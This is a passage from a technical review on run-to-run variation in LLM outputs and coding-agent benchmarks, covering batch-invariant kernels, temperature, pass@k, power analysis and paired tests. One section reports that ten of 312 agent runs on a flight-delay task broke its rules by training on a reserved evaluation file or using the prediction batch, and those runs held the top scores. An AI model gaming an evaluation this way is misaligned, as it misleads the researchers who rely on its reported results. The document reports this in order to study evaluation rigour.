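*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of load by giving 1,319 school mathematics problems to two open-weight models with greedy decoding, sending 8 at a time, then 64, then all at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems (60%) and the final answer on 33 (2.5%). For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems (37%) and the answer on 16 (1.2%). Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points for both models because some answers became wrong while others became right. In data-processing tasks, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that the text of greedy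 outputs differed only 1 to 7% of the time and that the outputs were equivalent in meaning over 99% of the time.

Hosted models can vary much more. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) sent eight sets of multiple-choice questions to five models ten times each, with the temperature at 0, top-p at 1 and a fixed seed. When the prompt included a few solved examples, GPT-4o chose the same answer all ten times on 99.6% of the questions in one logic task, but gave identical text all ten times on only 37%. On college mathematics, it chose the same answer every time on only half of the questions and never produced identical text all ten times.

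Atil and colleagues found that accuracy on some tasks differed by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst of ten runs. Their study is often cited for a gap of 70 points, which is the difference between two ways of scoring those runs. The first counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the second only if all ten did. The Mixtral model scored 75% on college mathematics by the first count and 3% by the second. Zhao and colleagues describe the gap as one between observed outcomes, but no two runs were 70 points apart.

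Two other results fit the batching explanation. Longer answers were less stable, and a copy of Llama-3-8B that Atil and colleagues ran on their own GPUs, without the optimisations that servers use, gave the same output every time.

The most relevant measurements for software engineering concern code review. In *Measuring Determinism in Large Language Models for Software Code Review*, Klishevich, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2025) asked four models to assess 70 changes to Java programs. Each model answered five questions about each change, with three versions of the prompt of different lengths and five runs at temperature 0, for a total of 21,000 responses. The researchers then computed the correlation between the ratings from different runs, where 1 means that the ratings rise and fall together perfectly.

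| Question | Human experts | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to write the code | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Hours including testing | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Author's experience | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Maintainability | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

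These models are now old, but it is still useful to know that the two GPT models were less stable on more subjective questions. GPT-4o's maintainability ratings had a correlation of 0.55 between runs, so the ratings from one run account for only about 30% of the variation in another (0.55 squared). A study that used such ratings as data could reach a different finding if it were rerun.

The human column isn't quite comparable with the model columns, because it measures how far different experts agree with one another, while the model columns measure how far a model agrees with itself. A reviewer who gave the same poor ratings every time would do very well on the second measure. Correlation also misses uniform shifts, so if a second run rated every change one step higher, the correlation would still be 1.

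### Getting identical answers on your own hardware

A researcher with an open-weight model can now remove most of this variation by turning on batch-invariant kernels in vLLM or SGLang, the two main serving programs. The setting is the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` in vLLM and the option `--enable-deterministic-inference` in SGLang. The vLLM mode is still in beta, but its developers have verified it on dozens of models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which introduced the SGLang mode, reports up to 18 distinct answers in 50 trials with normal settings and exactly one with the new mode.

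The price has varied widely with the model, the hardware and the load:

| Measured by | Cost of batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers, on one GPU |
| LMSYS | 34% more time on average, on one GPU |
| Gond and colleagues | 415 tokens per second instead of 931 when one of 11 requests needs identical output |
| Zhao and colleagues | Up to 74% less output per second, on much larger models |
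| Xin and colleagues | 1.6 to 6.3 times the delay per token in SGLang, and 2.8 to 10.3 times in vLLM, on four GPUs |

The worst of these slowdowns would be unacceptable for a commercial service, but a research team with a fixed list of tasks may be able to wait. Newer methods may also reduce the delay. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, so that the standard kernels always add in the same order. Gond and colleagues let the server work normally, then recompute short stretches of the answer under fixed conditions and discard anything that doesn't match. Xin and colleagues fix only the few batch-dependent values that determine which kernel runs, and report delays 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal.

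A simpler approach is to keep the batches the same. Sending requests one at a time does this, but it is much slower. vLLM's *Reproducibility* describes a setting for fixed lists of prompts that makes scheduling deterministic, so the same list is batched the same way each time. However, adding or removing one prompt can change the batches, and therefore the answers to other prompts.

None of these methods carries over to different equipment. vLLM guarantees the same output only on the same hardware and vLLM version, and Zhao and colleagues also exclude changes in number format and number of GPUs. A second team that can't get the same equipment is much more likely to get identical text with FP32. Yuan and colleagues say that FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, which stores the model in BF16 but calculates in FP32, uses 34% less memory than full FP32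 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

Researchers should also test the mode on their own setup. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried an early version of vLLM's mode on several small models, and every one still gave different answers in different batches. The software has improved since, but Xin and colleagues found a remaining problem in SGLang. With random sampling and a fixed seed, answers still changed when another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, and stayed the same only when every request sampled with temperature alone. A simple test is to send one prompt many times, mixed in with other prompts of various lengths, and count the distinct answers. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a ready-made version.

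Default seeds can instead hide variation. In its deterministic mode, SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the request specifies another. A researcher who samples one prompt ten times with this default to measure how much the answers vary will get ten identical answers and may conclude that the model is consistent. Each repeated run needs its own seed, which the paper should list.

Identical output is most clearly worth pursuing when another team needs to regenerate the exact labels behind a finding. For benchmark scores, Yuan and colleagues advise sampling several times, if the budget allows, and reporting the average with its uncertainty. For a single greedy run, they advise using FP32.

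### Why users of hosted models cannot do the same

All of these remedies require control of the server. Users of a hosted model choose the prompt and a few settings, while the provider chooses the kernels, number format, GPUs and caching, and may also replace the model. Other customers determine the load.

A provider could run batch-invariant kernels for all its customers, but this would slow the service, and most of them do not need identical text. In the test by Gond and colleagues, one request that needed identical output halved the speed of the ten others in its batch. Atil and colleagues report that industry insiders said that mixing different users' requests may be essential to using the hardware efficiently.

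Users of hosted models can still measure the variation and limit its effects. They can roughly estimate how often answers change under different loads by sending a sample of the study's prompts ten times each, at different hours. Asking for short answers should help on labeling tasks, because there are fewer tokens at which a near-tie can flip, though cutting a model's reasoning short may make it less accurate. If a label changes between requests, the majority label from several requests is steadier than the label from a single request, but it costs several times as much.

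## How coding agents diverge between identical runs

A near-tie between two tokens can change the wording of a model's response. With a single request, this affects only that answer, but a coding agent may send dozens of requests for one task, and each response determines which command runs next. If the responses in two identical runs differ by a word, the agent can soon be reading different files in each.

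### How a different word leads to a different fix

At each step of a trial, the harness runs the command in the model's response, then adds the response and the command's result to the input for the next step:

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ⊕ Gₖ ⊕ Rₖ

Here Cₖ is the input at step k, Gₖ is the model's response, Rₖ is the result of the command, and ⊕ means that one text follows the other. In a single answer, two runs can diverge only through the model's own words, but in an agent's trial, a different command also brings in different outside information, perhaps hundreds of lines from a file that the other run never opens. Edits also persist, so every later test runs on the edited program.

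Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much identical runs diverge, using three open-weight models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further as a coding agent, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in both nano-agent, a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, the harness that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. Each combination ran at temperature 0 and at the temperature that the model's developers recommend. Running each of the 12 configurations ten times on every task produced 60,000 trials, averaging about 31 tool calls each.

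One of the tasks asks for a small change to Django, a Python web framework. The agent has to let programmers loop directly over the pages that Django's Paginator class makes from a long list. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. Then one wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file whose location the model had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. The first found the right file but put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second explored the code more widely, found the right place and solved the task.

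The example shows how a small difference can grow, but it doesn't prove that the wording caused the failure. Testing whether it did would require restarting the trial many times from each of the two sentences and comparing the success rates.

Early divergence was the rule, however. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs in nano-agent and recorded the first token at which they differed, counting from the end of the shared prompt:

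| Model | Median first difference, recommended temperature | Median first difference, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | Token 5 | Token 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | Token 9 | Token 32 |
| Devstral-2 | Token 115 | Token 212 |

Greedy decoding made runs diverge later, but even the latest median point of divergence falls within the first 1% of a trial. At temperature 0, the causes include batching, which affects the server's arithmetic, and any differences in how the tools behave.

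Most of a trial happens after the runs have diverged. The results can still match, because commands can bring the runs back together. For example, two agents that try different fixes may see the same failing test and end up with equivalent programs. Researchers have to compare the runs' scores to learn how often the divergence matters.

### Ten runs on the same 500 tasks

The table gives the average share of tasks solved over ten runs, in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in points.

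| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 points, for Qwen3-32B in nano-agent at temperature 0.6, to 6.0 points, for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0. Most researchers will see smaller differences between runs. The best and worst of ten runs usually lie about three standard deviations apart, while two runs picked at random differ by a little more than one on average, or about 1.7 points at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points.

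Even so, 1.7 points is as large as many improvements that papers report. Most researchers run an agent once per task and publish the result as its pass@1. If one run scores 31% and a run with a new prompt scores 33%, the new prompt may have had no effect.

Temperature 0 didn't make the scores steadier. The standard deviation rose in four of the six combinations of model and harness and stayed the same in two. The abstract reports standard deviations above 1.5 points at temperature 0, but only three of the six exceed that; the others are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. The rises are uncertain, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the true value could easily be 30% lower or 80% higher than the measured one. The data do show that temperature 0 didn't make these agents repeatable.

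The choice of harness affected the score far more than chance did. At the same temperature, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. The two harnesses offer different tools, and nano-agent allowed up to 500 tool calls while R2E-Gym allowed 100. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gap, but repeating the study with the same model in the other harness would change the score by nearly 30 percentage points.

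Both harnesses kept the full history of each trial in the model's input. Many commercial harnesses instead have the model summarise the older parts when the history grows long. These summaries can also differ between runs and cause them to diverge, an effect Bjarnason and colleagues leave to future work.

### What temperature 0 did to one model

In the nano-agent harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. The standard deviation was 1.0 at both temperatures, so the 11-point gap is far too large to be chance. In the R2E-Gym harness, the model's solve rate dropped by 15.2 points. Devstral-2's solve rate hardly changed in either harness, and neither did Qwen3-32B's in nano-agent.

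Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. Other explanations also fit. For example, the model's training may have relied on sampled output, and it may get stuck in loops when it decodes greedily. Either way, a researcher who set the temperature to 0 for reproducibility would have measured a much weaker agent with no gain in precision.

Temperature could even change a paper's conclusion about a training method, even if the paper reported the setting and repeated its runs many times. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with extra training, so comparing the two shows what the training achieved. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% against Qwen3-32B's 23.9% at the recommended temperatures, but 19.2% against 22.3% at temperature 0.

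### pass@k and pass^k

Agents with the same pass@1 may solve the same tasks in every run or different ones each time. Two other measures, averaged over the tasks, distinguish these cases. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

A researcher who has run every task m times can estimate both from the number of successes on each task. With N tasks and cᵢ successes on task i, the formulas that Bjarnason and colleagues use are:

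pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a.

Suppose an agent solves one task in 4 of 10 runs, and k is 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the runs. Six runs failed, so C(6, 3) = 20 of those choices contain only failures, and the other 100 contain at least one success. The task's contribution to pass@3 is therefore 100/120, or 0.83. C(4, 3) = 4 choices contain only successes, so its contribution to pass^3 is 4/120, or 0.03.

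The formulas give unbiased estimates of pass@k and pass^k if the runs are independent. Taking 0.4 as the true success rate instead gives 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78 for pass@3 and 0.4³ = 0.06 for pass^3, but with few runs this shortcut tends to understate pass@k and overstate pass^k. The formulas need at least k runs, so they cannot estimate pass@5 from three runs per task.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) was 52.9%, and pass^5 (success in all five) was 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%, so the chance of success must vary a great deal between tasks. In five attempts, the agent would fail every time on about 47% of tasks and have mixed results on about 37%, or about 187 of the 500 tasks.

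Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k and pass^k optimistic and pessimistic bounds. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run tests on several candidate fixes, and pass^k is useful to someone who lets an agent work unsupervised every night. Both depend heavily on k, so they are hard to interpret unless k is reported.

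### A steady average over unsteady tasks

In *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced a widely used harness, GPT-4 attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite six times. Each run solved between 52 and 56 tasks, and the standard deviation of the solve rate was only 0.49 percentage points. But the six runs together solved 98 different tasks, so each run missed almost half of them.

An average can stay steady while its parts change because good and bad luck on different tasks largely cancel out. If the outcomes of the tasks are independent and task i has a probability pᵢ of passing, the standard deviation of a run's score is:

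SD = √(Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

A task that always passes or always fails adds nothing to the variance in the number of tasks passed, while a task that passes half the time adds the most, 0.25. If 200 of 500 tasks passed or failed independently with even odds and the other 300 never changed, the variance would be 50 and the standard deviation about 7 tasks, or 1.4 percentage points. That is close to what Bjarnason and colleagues typically measured. Chance could therefore decide the outcome of hundreds of tasks even when the score varies by only one or two points.

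Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, looked at where the variation sits. AgentLens tests coding assistants on 16 scenarios from programmers' daily work, each with two simulated users, one neutral and one mildly rude, which makes 32 cases. The team ran the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times under one configuration and counted how often each case passed its automatic checks:

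| Passes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Half of the benchmark's 32 cases gave the same result in every run and half did not, though Podivilov and colleagues describe the unstable cases as a small set. They deliberately chose a mid-range model to bring out the variation, so a stronger model might well have fewer unstable cases. All of the variation came from particular cases, and repeating the runs shows which ones.

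AgentLens's overall quality index, by contrast, had a standard deviation of 0.94 points out of 100. The index averages the pass rate with five ratings by a language model, so the pass rate makes up a sixth of it. With 32 cases, half of them unstable, the pass rate alone probably varied by around 5 points between runs. Reporting only the index would make the agent look far more repeatable than a developer would find it on any one task.

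On a larger benchmark with a newer model, a minority of tasks were unstable. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* compares two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 70.6% and 72.8%. The result changed on 53 of the 500 tasks, or 10.6%. This count misses some unstable tasks, because a task that passes half the time will give the same result in both runs half the time.

The difference between the two runs also matters to researchers who study why agents fail. Of the 147 tasks that failed in the lower-scoring run, 32 passed in the other. A paper that categorized the failures from that run alone would include many that a second attempt might have avoided. Running each task several times would let researchers separate the tasks an agent cannot do from those it sometimes gets wrong.

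Passing trials need the same caution. A different paper with the same short title, *AgentLens: Revealing The Lucky Pass Problem in SWE-Agent Evaluation* (2026), examined trials by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 10.7% of the trials that passed, the agent had retried blindly, broken things it had already fixed, skipped verification or worked in a disordered sequence. Such a pass seems less likely to recur than one based on understanding the bug, but the 10.7% figure doesn't measure how often the agents would pass again.

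### One task, 312 runs

Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks show how averages vary, but a company with one job to do will care about the spread of results on that job. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, therefore gave agents the same task many times. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a flight in the United States will leave at least 15 minutes late, and had up to 40 experiments to improve it.

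The researchers scored the finished program on a million flights that no agent had seen. They used AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The original program scored 0.7148.

Three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) each ran with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash). Each of the six pairings ran 52 times with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, which is smaller than the typical standard deviation within one pairing (0.0107).

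Two runs of the same pairing were thus likely to differ by more than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka drew three runs from each of two pairings that used the same model, the pairing that was weaker overall came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the draws. Little of this spread came from scoring, since retraining the same finished program reproduced its score to within about 0.0002 in the runs they checked.

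The agents took different approaches. Some chose methods that needed little computation, and 95 runs used less than a quarter of the computing budget even though they carried out all 40 experiments. Within each pairing, runs that used more of the budget tended to score higher. This correlation is consistent with the idea that early choices affect the rest of a run, but an agent may also use more of the budget because its search is already going well.

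Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules, including the seven highest-scoring runs. Five trained on a labelled file that the rules reserved for evaluation. The other five computed statistics from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. Leaving out all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the gap between the pairings' averages.

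Anyone who publishes the best of many runs should therefore check how the agent achieved it. A second team would also struggle to reproduce a score that came from breaking the rules. Agents break them in about 3% of runs on average, so three new runs would all follow the rules roughly 91% of the time and score far below 0.8293. The team might then suspect a mistake in its own setup, when the original score came from a rare shortcut.

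In the study, every run that followed the rules beat the original program, so a few runs are enough to show that agents can improve it. Taking the best rule-abiding result of three attempts also raised the median score from 0.7412 to 0.7493. A change of model was harder to detect. The larger GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than GLM-5.3 Flash over about 150 runs of each, but the smaller model would still score higher in 28% of comparisons that used one run of each.

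All of these results come from one task. When the researchers tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the agents' improvement remained. The spread within a pairing was still larger than the spread between pairings, at 0.0060 against 0.0021.

### Why the spread differs between studies

Some agents vary very little between runs. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) introduces a tool for coding agents and tests it five times on SWE-bench Verified with the model MiniMax M2.5. The scores ranged from 79.6% to 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. With only five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1 points, so the agent may vary more than it appears to. Even the worst run beat the reference score of 76.4% by 3.2 points, but the baseline has only one run, so its variation is unknown.

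High scores also limit the variation between runs. By the formula above, an agent that solves 95% of 500 tasks cannot have a standard deviation of much more than 1 point, while one that solves half could reach 2.2. The best current models should therefore vary less on SWE-bench Verified than the older models Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The newer models' scores are also closer together, so small differences between runs can still reverse their ranking.

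Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-NFI* that the spread between runs depends on what the researcher measures. Their 188 tasks ask an agent to improve code without changing what it does, for example by adding documentation or improving error handling. They ran eight agents five times each. For five of the agents, the average improvement had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points. Only outputs that preserved the program's behaviour received an improvement score, and the share that did so varied by 0.7 to 2.0 points. The steadiest agent, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-4.1, scored exactly 0.0 in all five runs. Fewer than 5% of its valid outputs preserved the program's behaviour, and those showed no improvement on average.

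Coding agents can produce very different results when they repeat a long, open-ended task. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) has coding agents build or extend other agents, then tests the result on six cases that the builder never saw. GPT-5.6 Sol extended a tutoring program three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.0, 33.3 and 56.8 in three attempts at building an agent that repairs bugs.

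Several things probably widen that spread. The agent works for a long time, so its early choices can affect more of the later work. A product that fails to start scores zero. The finished product also calls a language model, which adds randomness beyond the agent's own. Each score covers a single task, so luck is not averaged out across tasks.

Variation between runs can limit what a paper can claim. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents update web applications over ten successive requests, ran the models from Anthropic and OpenAI three times each and the open models once. It warns that score differences of about 0.01 do not establish a ranking.

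A researcher can't safely borrow a standard deviation from another paper unless the agent, tasks, measure and test machines are all similar. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, changing only the machines' resources moved scores on a benchmark of command-line tasks by 6 points.

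## How many runs a study needs and how to compare the results

*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that about two thirds reported no repeated runs. The true share may be a little lower, since some teams may have repeated their runs without mentioning it in the paper. The yearly number without repeats rose from 31 in 2023 to 205 in 2025, though the field also grew fast. Cao and colleagues also questioned 49 researchers, who often knew that they should repeat experiments but hadn't done so, partly for lack of time.

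Repeating an agent's run on 500 tasks is expensive, so a team needs to know how much precision each extra run adds, which depends on what the team wants to claim.

### Variation between runs and the choice of tasks

An agent's score varies between identical runs, and it would also have been different if the benchmark's creators had picked other tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two effects by treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. For N tasks with m runs each, the variance of the average score is:

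Var = (B + W / m) / N

B is the between-task variance, or how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task. W is the within-task variance, the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where p is the agent's chance of passing a given task. The standard error is the square root of Var. About 95% of the time, a measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, B and W add up to P(1 − P), where P is the overall pass rate. At a 50% pass rate the sum is 0.25, so one run on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.25 / 500), or 2.2 points. Extra runs reduce only the part of the error that comes from W. In the SWE-bench experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, which implies a W of about 0.11 (0.015² × 500) and leaves about 0.14 for B. The table shows the effect of extra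 runs with those values.

| Runs per task | Standard error on these 500 tasks, in points | Standard error including the choice of tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.7 |

The middle column applies if a paper says that an agent solves 50% of SWE-bench Verified, or if another team repeats the study on the same benchmark, because the tasks are fixed. The right-hand column applies if the paper says that the agent can fix half of the bugs programmers meet, and in that case the money is better spent on more tasks after about five runs.

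Even the figures in the right-hand column are optimistic when tasks come in related groups. In Miller's example, a reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, because several questions about one passage provide less information than the same number about separate passages. Bug-fixing tasks from the same software project probably overlap in a similar way.

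Counting five runs on 500 tasks as 2,500 independent results is also a mistake. In this example, it would give a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 1.8. The correct figure comes from averaging each task's five results first, then computing the standard error from the 500 averages.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the uncertainty. Miller imagines a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 from question to question. At temperature 1, the variance between questions (B) is 1/12 and the average variance within a question (W) is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it either always passes or always fails a given question. W drops to zero, but B rises to 1/4, the same total as before. The score is therefore as uncertain an estimate of how the model does on questions of this kind as a single run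 at temperature 1, and repeating the run can no longer improve it.

### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new agent beats an old one on a fixed benchmark. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of s between runs and the team runs each agent n times, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of √(2s² / n).

Two conventions fix the rest. The team accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, so it announces one only if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d, which requires d to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So d must equal (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2s² / n), which rearranges to:

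n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

With s at 1.5 points and a gain of 2 points, n is 8.8, so the team needs nine runs of each agent. A gain of 1 point takes 36, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. The formula reproduces the power analysis that Bjarnason and colleagues published for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their data:

| Gain to detect | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
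|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The small numbers in this table are too low, because the formula assumes that the team knows s. A t-test, which accounts for estimating s from the same few runs, needs about one more run of each agent. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this assumption on their 12 configurations and 11 passed, but ten runs per configuration would reveal only a large departure from a bell curve.

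Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used the same formula, with the constant rounded up to 16, and calculated that telling two agents apart on their single flight-delay task takes 39 to 113 runs. They needed more runs because the gaps were only 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 for a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. They also point out that they chose the widest gaps after seeing the data, which makes the required number of runs look smaller than it should. A team planning a study should instead use the smallest difference that would change its decision.

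Running too few trials also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With one run of each agent and s at 1.5, a gap has to exceed 4.2 points to count as significant. An agent with a true advantage of 1 point will usually miss that threshold, and if it passes, the paper will report an advantage at least four times the true one.

A baseline that was run only once limits how small a difference a study can detect. If a team runs its own agent ten times and compares the average with one published score, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(1 + 1/10), or 1.6 points. The gap must then exceed 3.1 points to be statistically significant, and hundreds more runs of the new agent would barely lower that threshold. Only rerunning the baseline would lower it substantially.

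All of this concerns a fixed list of tasks. If the claim extends to tasks outside the benchmark, the smallest detectable gap is larger. In Miller's version of the calculation it is:

d = 2.8 × √((V + W₁ / m + W₂ / m) / N)

W₁ and W₂ are the two agents' within-task variances, and V is the variance across tasks of the difference between their chances of success. In Miller's example, a test has 198 questions, with V = 1/9 and W₁ = W₂ = 1/6. The smallest gap the test can detect is about 13 percentage points with one answer per question, about 7.5 with ten, and still 6.6 with unlimited answers.

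With the same V, a 500-task benchmark has a floor of 4.2 points. Nine runs could establish that one agent is 2 points better on SWE-bench Verified, but because 2 points is below the floor, no number of runs could establish that the advantage carries over to similar tasks. Lowering the floor to 2 points would require a V of about 0.026 or less, which means that the agents' chances of solving any one task typically differ by no more than 16 points. Two versions of one agent may well be that similar, but agents built on different models may not be.

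### Comparing two agents task by task

Both agents usually attempt the same tasks, and a comparison that ignores this wastes information. Hard tasks lower both scores and easy ones raise both, so subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task cancels out much of the variation. Miller calculates that this pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions and there is no within-task variation.

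For tasks that end in a pass or a fail, the usual paired method for comparing two agents is McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. If the agents are equally good, each of those tasks is equally likely to favour either one. With b tasks that only agent A solved and c that only agent B solved, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

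Suppose A solves 310 of 500 tasks and B solves 290. Treated as two separate samples, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 3.1 points, so it could easily be chance. The paired result depends on how the disagreements fall:

| | Only A solved | Only B solved | Test statistic | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that mostly solve the same tasks | 40 | 20 | 6.7 | Yes |
| Agents that solve many different tasks | 90 | 70 | 2.5 | No |

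Nobody can compute this from two published percentages, which is a good reason to publish the result of every trial.

The two runs of Qwen3.7 Max mentioned earlier are a useful check on the test because both used the same model. One run solved 32 tasks that the other did not, and the other solved 21 that the first did not, which gives a statistic of 2.3. The test correctly finds no significant difference.

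McNemar's test on one run of each agent can still mislead if something affects a whole run at once, such as a slow test machine or a change at the provider, because the test assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which Reimers and Gurevych compared pairs of identical systems by one score each and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons instead of the intended 5%. Those were trained systems, and the luck of one training run affects every answer. A team can look for such shifts by comparing the measured standard deviation between runs with √(W / N), the value that independent tasks would produce. A much larger measured value means that something is affecting whole runs.

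With several runs per agent, the researcher averages each task's results and applies a paired t-test to the differences. Jarmak's own tool for building coding tests provides an example. In a single run on five tasks, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one task, with a lead of 0.300, accounted for most of it. Jarmak ran both configurations three more times. The lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the task that had shown the 0.300 lead showed no difference. Repeating the runs did not add tasks, so the test still had only five pairs.

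Pairing works only if both agents receive the same task. Jarmak abandoned one planned comparison because, under the same task name, one agent worked on a modified copy of the code and the other worked on the original.

### Intervals, effect sizes and rankings

A confidence interval is more informative than a statement that a difference is significant. In the example where the two agents mostly solve the same tasks, the difference is 4 points, with an interval from about 1 to 7. A reader deciding whether to pay for agent A would want to know that the gain might be as small as one point.

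The bootstrap computes an interval without a formula. The researcher draws 500 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats and keeping both agents' results for each task together, and computes the difference between the agents' scores. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many tasks, where the standard error serves the same purpose. It is useful for scores that are not averages, such as the F-score, which combines counts from the whole data set.

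The bootstrap is unreliable when it resamples only a handful of runs. Three runs have only ten distinct resamples, so the confidence interval tends to be too narrow. Jarmak cites reinforcement learning experiments by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer in which bootstrap tests on fewer than ten runs gave false positives about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

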